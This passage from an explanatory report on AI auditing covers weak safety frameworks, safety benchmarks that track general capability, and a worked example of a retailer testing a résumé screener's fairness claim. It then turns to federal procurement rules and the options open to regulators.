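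A more serious objection is that auditors do not yet have good standards to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are demanding, and a company may behave better than its policy requires. The policies' vague wording is a bigger problem for auditors, because even with full access they could not tell whether a company had kept a promise to pause development "as appropriate".

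Mandatory audits could make company policies vaguer, because a company audited against its own policy has a reason to avoid specific commitments. The FTC's privacy assessors once checked Google in a similar way, against goals that Google had set. Auditors therefore need some outside criteria. Supporters of audits can reply that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 percent, so much better policies are already possible.

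The tests themselves can also mislead. *Safetywashing*, the 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. For each of dozens of language models, the researchers combined results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models correlated with the ranking by capability, with 1 meaning that the two rankings were identical.

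Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score on this test just by building a more capable model. Correlations were much weaker for several tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety, as one would expect.

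People benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause, so the improvement has value even if the correlation is high. The results also depend on which models the researchers included, and those models are long out of date. An auditor can still use the method to ask whether a model is safer than others of similar ability.

Audits may create false confidence. A company that passes an AAL-1 audit can advertise the result, and few customers will know that AAL-1 is the lowest level or that it assumes the company told the truth. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the audit's level and limits. This is necessary but not sufficient, since HireVue's announcement contradicted the limits its auditor had stated. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a legal requirement for audits could encourage auditors to "churn out" cheap ones, and they propose an official body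 that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

Voluntary audits can put the companies that allow them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's risk report drew criticism because the company let METR compare the private version with the public one. A rival that admits no auditors may have a worse gap between what it knows and what it publishes, but it will not face the same criticism. A legal duty to admit auditors would remove that advantage, provided the law also specified what they could see and publish.

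## How to check a vendor's claim

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to check one claim about its research. Most buyers of AI products will never get that kind of access, but they can ask a vendor for specific evidence and notice if the vendor doesn't provide it.

Suppose a furniture retailer has tried Tamarind, the invented résumé screener, on 200 applicants for warehouse jobs and is deciding whether to use it for all its hiring. The vendor's brochure reads "Independently audited as fair, with an impact ratio of 0.93 for women". The retailer can check this claim in seven steps. The order matters because the retailer must know what a figure measures before recomputing it, and can hold the vendor only to a precise promise.

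| Step | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the claim so that it could be false | The vendor confirms or corrects the new wording | "Fairness is at the heart of Tamarind" |
| 2. Identify what the auditor tested | Version, dates, employers, jobs, settings and pass mark | "We audit our platform every year" |
| 3. Ask who tested, who paid, what they saw and who controlled publication | The auditor's name, the fee terms, a list of what the auditor saw, and the full report | "A leading independent firm" |
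| 4. Recompute the figures | Counts for each group at each employer, including applicants of unknown sex | The ratio alone, because "the data are confidential" |
| 5. Test the product on the buyer's own data | A trial on applicants whom the buyer chooses | A demonstration with the vendor's sample résumés |
| 6. Put the claim in the contract | The same wording as in step 1, with a remedy if it proves false | "The brochure is not part of the agreement" |
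| 7. Retest after deployment | Agreed dates, and agreed consequences of a bad result | Last year's certificate |

### Rewriting the claim

"Fair" can mean many things, so the retailer should write a more specific claim and ask the vendor to confirm it. It might write, "In 2026, version 4 of Tamarind selected women at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men at every employer in the audit." A single employer with a ratio of 0.7 would make that claim false. If the vendor accepts everything except "at every employer", the retailer knows to check the results for individual employers.

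Professional auditors can work in the same way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", in which the auditor turns a law or standard into a published list of conditions, each precise enough that evidence can show whether it is met. The auditor reviews the vendor's documents, verifies them (for example by watching staff repeat a calculation) and publishes a verdict on each condition. The paper develops conditions for New York City's bias-audit law, covering the bias figures, who in the company is responsible for them, and whether the company has assessed the risks.

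BABL AI employees wrote the paper, and the company has used the framework in its New York audits since 2022. The paper includes no test of whether such audits catch more faults than other methods. The list is still useful to buyers because it shows what experienced auditors think a vendor should be able to produce.

### What the auditor tested

Under the same list, the vendor must disclose every setting a customer can change, say which settings affect who gets selected, and state which ones it used in the analysis. Gem's audit, for example, used only the default weights.

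The retailer should also ask what counted as "selected". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes software that lists candidates over several pages, so recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. A rate based on the median score would miss this effect.

In this case, the vendor explains that the auditor pooled records from 2,000 applicants for office jobs at a bank and the 200 applicants from the retailer's trial.

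### Who tested and what they could see

Writers disagree about what "third-party" means, so the retailer should ask who chose the auditor, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether the vendor could edit or withhold the report.

Access matters as much as independence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a discussion paper with no new experiments, compares four things that a company might show an auditor:

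- **Training data** can reveal that few of the résumés came from women. But developers can build models that behave quite differently from the same data.
- **The training procedure** shows what the developers told the model to aim for. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which ended up amplifying emotional posts. An auditor who saw that choice could have questioned it.
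- **The model's structure**, without its learned values, shows what information goes in and how the parts connect.
- **The finished model** shows how the product actually treats an applicant.

The paper concludes that auditors need at least "black-box" access to the finished model, meaning that they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. This is a sensible minimum, and a vendor can grant it without revealing its code. It does not show what the developers intended or how carefully they worked. The paper also calls the results of such tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong, since a vendor could connect the auditor to a different version. It later lists that problem among those still to solve. (For the most advanced models, the AI Assurance Levels offer a more detailed scale of access.)

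An auditor with too little access should say so. The lowest of the four overall grades in Kim and colleagues' assurance method is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This grade lets the auditor avoid passing or failing a product it could not properly examine, and a vendor would find it hard to advertise.

Kim and colleagues tried their method, which relies heavily on interviews, on two systems. They spoke to four people about a private company's document-tagging tool and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid. They learned that the company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. One employee called it "something that no one was asking for", and the company had already abandoned it. Six outside experts thought the method was usable.

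This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers did not collect the systems' data or performance results, and they interviewed none of the people who needed housing. Their trial therefore shows that interviews can uncover bad planning, but not that the method would detect a low impact ratio. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

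### Recomputing the ratio

The vendor supplies the counts, and the retailer separates the two employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Retailer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both | 540 of 1,100 | 500 of 1,100 | 0.93 |

The brochure's figure of 0.93 is correct, but it mostly reflects results at the bank, which supplied 91 percent of the records. At the retailer, Tamarind selected women at half the rate of men.

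The retailer has only 200 applicants, so it should check how much of this could be chance. If a tool selects a of n women and b of m men, the standard error of the logarithm of the impact ratio is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

For the retailer this is √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100), or about 0.235. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.235), or about 1.58, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.79. The true ratio is quite uncertain, but the whole interval lies below 0.8.

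*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls for error margins like these, along with a significance test. Its test for groups of 30 or more gives a probability of about 0.002, meaning that if Tamarind really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in about one sample in 500.

If some applicants did not state their sex, the retailer should also calculate the bounds described for New York's audits. Some auditors fill such gaps by inferring sex from other information, and the framework requires them to account for how errors in those guesses affect the ratio. According to the framework, New York officials indicated that auditors could use inferred labels in test data but not in records of real applicants.

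### What the retailer should ask next

A stricter pass mark at the retailer would explain very little of its lower ratio, though the vendor might offer that explanation because 40 percent of men passed there, compared with 50 percent at the bank. A stricter pass mark can lower the ratio, as in the Aon example. But if scores follow bell curves and the gap between men and women were the same as at the bank, raising the pass mark until 40 percent of men passed would lower the ratio only from 0.96 to about 0.95. Something else must differ, such as the job, the applicants or the other settings.

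The retailer should therefore ask:

- Did both employers use the same version and settings?
- What are the ratios at other employers that hire warehouse staff?
- Which parts of the résumés account for the gap? The vendor can change one detail at a time, such as a career gap, and score the résumés again.
- Does the score predict who does well in a warehouse, for women as well as men?
- Would another setting predict performance as well with a smaller gap?

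The retailer cannot yet explain the gap, whether or not it is lawful. Before going further, the retailer should stop rejecting applicants based on Tamarind's score, have someone reread the 140 rejected résumés, and talk to a lawyer.

### Testing on the buyer's own applicants

The retailer had to run Tamarind on its own applicants to discover the problem. Ideally, a buyer does this before any real decision depends on the tool, by scoring past applicants whose sex and race it knows. It should apply the pass mark it intends to use, and it should not show the vendor the test set in advance, because the vendor could then adjust the product to do well on it. The buyer also needs to check that privacy law allows this use of old applications and that the vendor will delete them afterwards.

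Past applicants are an imperfect test of Tamarind's accuracy, because the retailer knows how well people worked only if it hired them. If Tamarind rejects someone the retailer also turned away, the retailer cannot tell whether that person would have been a good worker. It can at least check whether Tamarind would have passed its best current employees.

### Contract terms

A buyer that is satisfied so far should put the claim from step 1 into the contract, together with terms that let it find out if the claim stops being true. For Tamarind, these could include:

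- the right to test the product, with enough access and time, and to hire an outsider to do it
- notice before any change of model, and a period in which the buyer can test the new version while still using the old one
- a choice of remedies after a bad result, such as a repair, a return to the old version or cancellation without a fee

Notice that a vendor is replacing a model is of little use to a buyer that cannot try the new one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of a new federal clause, which combines notice with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava concedes that private buyers lack the government's bargaining power.

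A vendor that cannot guarantee an impact ratio at every pass mark could still guarantee one at agreed settings and promise to help investigate if the ratio falls.

The contract should also specify who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this choice to a legal presumption. Suppose Tamarind selects 8 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women in one month. The ratio is again 0.5, but the interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.40. Tamarind passes if the contract presumes that the tool is acceptable until the data show a ratio below 0.8, but fails if the vendor must show that the ratio is above 0.8.

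The paper points out that a presumption of compliance gives companies a reason to release as little data as possible. This favours putting the burden of proof on the vendor, which made the claim and usually holds most of the evidence. But a small customer may never have enough applicants for the vendor to meet that burden. At a selection rate of 40 percent, the vendor would need data on more than 230 men and 230 women to show a ratio above 0.8, even if its tool selected equal shares of each. A workable contract might let the vendor combine several months of data, but only from that customer and for the same kind of job.

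### Retesting

The retailer should repeat the test at fixed intervals and whenever the vendor changes the model or the retailer changes the settings or starts hiring for a different kind of job. Frequent tests produce false alarms. If Tamarind treats men and women equally and the retailer tests it every quarter for five years at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns about this and adds that reusing the same data in several audits makes the statistics even less reliable.

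After one bad quarter, the buyer should check the claim on new applicants rather than cancel automatically. The parties should agree on this rule in advance. Otherwise the vendor can dismiss every bad result as chance, and the buyer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants.

### Federal purchasing rules

The US government asks its vendors for many of the same things. Its main guidance is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew after that date. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

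Agencies must test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must let them evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they defined themselves, which should resemble the data in actual use and stay hidden from the vendor. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. An agency that lets the vendor run the tests must demand results detailed enough, where practicable, for someone else to verify or reproduce.

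Contracts also must not stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally. This prevents the kind of secrecy that HireVue's legal agreement imposed on readers, but only inside the government, so it gives a rejected applicant no right to see the results.

Other protections are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should also consider asking for notice of new AI features. A companion memo is stricter about "high-impact" uses, which include decisions about jobs and credit. According to National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause high-impact systems that do not meet the memo's minimum requirements, and must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

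OMB sets no maximum error rate and no measure of fairness, so each agency has to choose its own. An agency that buys Tamarind could require separate impact ratios for each job, but it could also choose an easier test. The words "where practicable" also allow an agency without technical staff to do very little.

The newest rules are narrower. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, first published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that covered "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the clause applies only if a large language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. If Tamarind used an older kind of model,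 the clause would not cover it, but OMB's memorandum would.

The clause lets the government run automated tests on the products it covers for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors the government chooses, and suspend their use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Wiley adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use those terms to remove these rights.

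The duty to report changes is weaker. A vendor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs worse. A vendor that never tests for bias will not know that bias has increased. Buyers who copy the clause should ask for notice of every new version before its release.

The rules could still change. GSA can withdraw the clause, which it issued as a deviation from its regulations, and it plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. In comments on an earlier draft, PSC (2026), a contractors' trade association, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found some commenters relieved by the final text but worried about how it would work in practice. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also issued purchasing guidance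 to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those aims seem more relevant to a chatbot's answers than to whether a tool like Tamarind rejects too many women.

### What a small buyer can do

A company that hires ten people a year cannot negotiate like GSA, and it will rarely have enough applicants to measure an impact ratio. It can still email the vendor the questions from the first four steps with little effort. If the vendor will not say which version was tested, who audited it and how many people were in the test, the buyer should treat the product as untested and pay no extra for the claim.

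A buyer can also run small experiments. For example, it could take 30 old résumés, remove a career gap or change the first name in each, and compare the scores before and after. This takes perhaps an afternoon and does not require knowing anyone's sex or race. It will not find every kind of bias, but if scores rise whenever a career gap is removed, the buyer has evidence that the tool penalizes gaps, which the vendor's audit may not mention.

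The most useful habit is probably to read some of the rejected applications. Reading 50 randomly chosen rejections at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. If the reader would have interviewed ten of those people, the tool is not suitable for that job, even if it is certified. If the reader would have interviewed none of them, up to about 6 percent of all rejections could still be mistakes, by the 3/n rule.

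Small buyers can gain some bargaining power by acting together. A trade association with 50 members could pay for one test and negotiate standard contract terms. Each member would need to check that the test covered jobs like its own, or the association would repeat the pooled audit's mistake. A buyer on its own should prefer a monthly contract, because leaving may be the only remedy it can afford.

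### What regulators can do

Perhaps few companies will volunteer for closer scrutiny. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Buyers can only request such scrutiny, but regulators have at least five ways to compel it.

Regulators can demand the evidence a vendor held when it made its claim, as the FTC did with IntelliVision. This option takes the least work, since the vendor has to produce the evidence, and if it has none, that may settle the matter. But regulators need staff who can recognize a weak study, and they usually act after customers have relied on the claim.

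Regulators can buy products and test them. If an expert needs half an hour to grade each answer, a test of 200 questions, like the one that refuted the claims about legal research tools, takes 100 hours of expert time. The regulator also has to pay for subscriptions. Hiring tools are harder to test, because invented résumés do not show how a tool treats a real pool of applicants. Vendors might also refuse to sell to a regulator or forbid testing in their terms of service, so the regulator may need legal power to test products anyway.

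A public register, like the one Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would let anyone compare audits and spot duplicates. It would cost little to run if companies filed the version, dates, counts and data sources in a standard form, though some would object to publishing figures that rivals and lawyers can use. Someone would still have to look for companies that didn't file. A register could also make bad audits look official, as the OECD's catalogue might, so each entry should show whether anyone has reviewed it.

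Stricter independence rules would address what *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve. A regulator could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, or assign auditors to companies. It could also limit how long an auditor can examine the same company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, sets this limit at ten years in a row. Such rules shrink the pool of auditors and probably raise fees, and an independent auditor can still be careless.

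Finally, regulators could penalise auditors as well as the companies that use the tools. Suppose an auditor earns $5,000 for a worthless audit and the regulator re-examines one audit in 20. The fine would have to exceed $100,000 to make such audits unprofitable on average. Fines of that size could drive small, honest firms out of the market and lead auditors to fill their reports with disclaimers.

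Fines for bad audits would also be unfair unless the regulator first set a clear standard for competent work. New York City, for example, requires enough data for a "statistically significant" audit. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that a test that presumes compliance can produce a significant result only against a tool. An auditor of a perfectly fair tool could collect data forever without meeting that reading of the rule.
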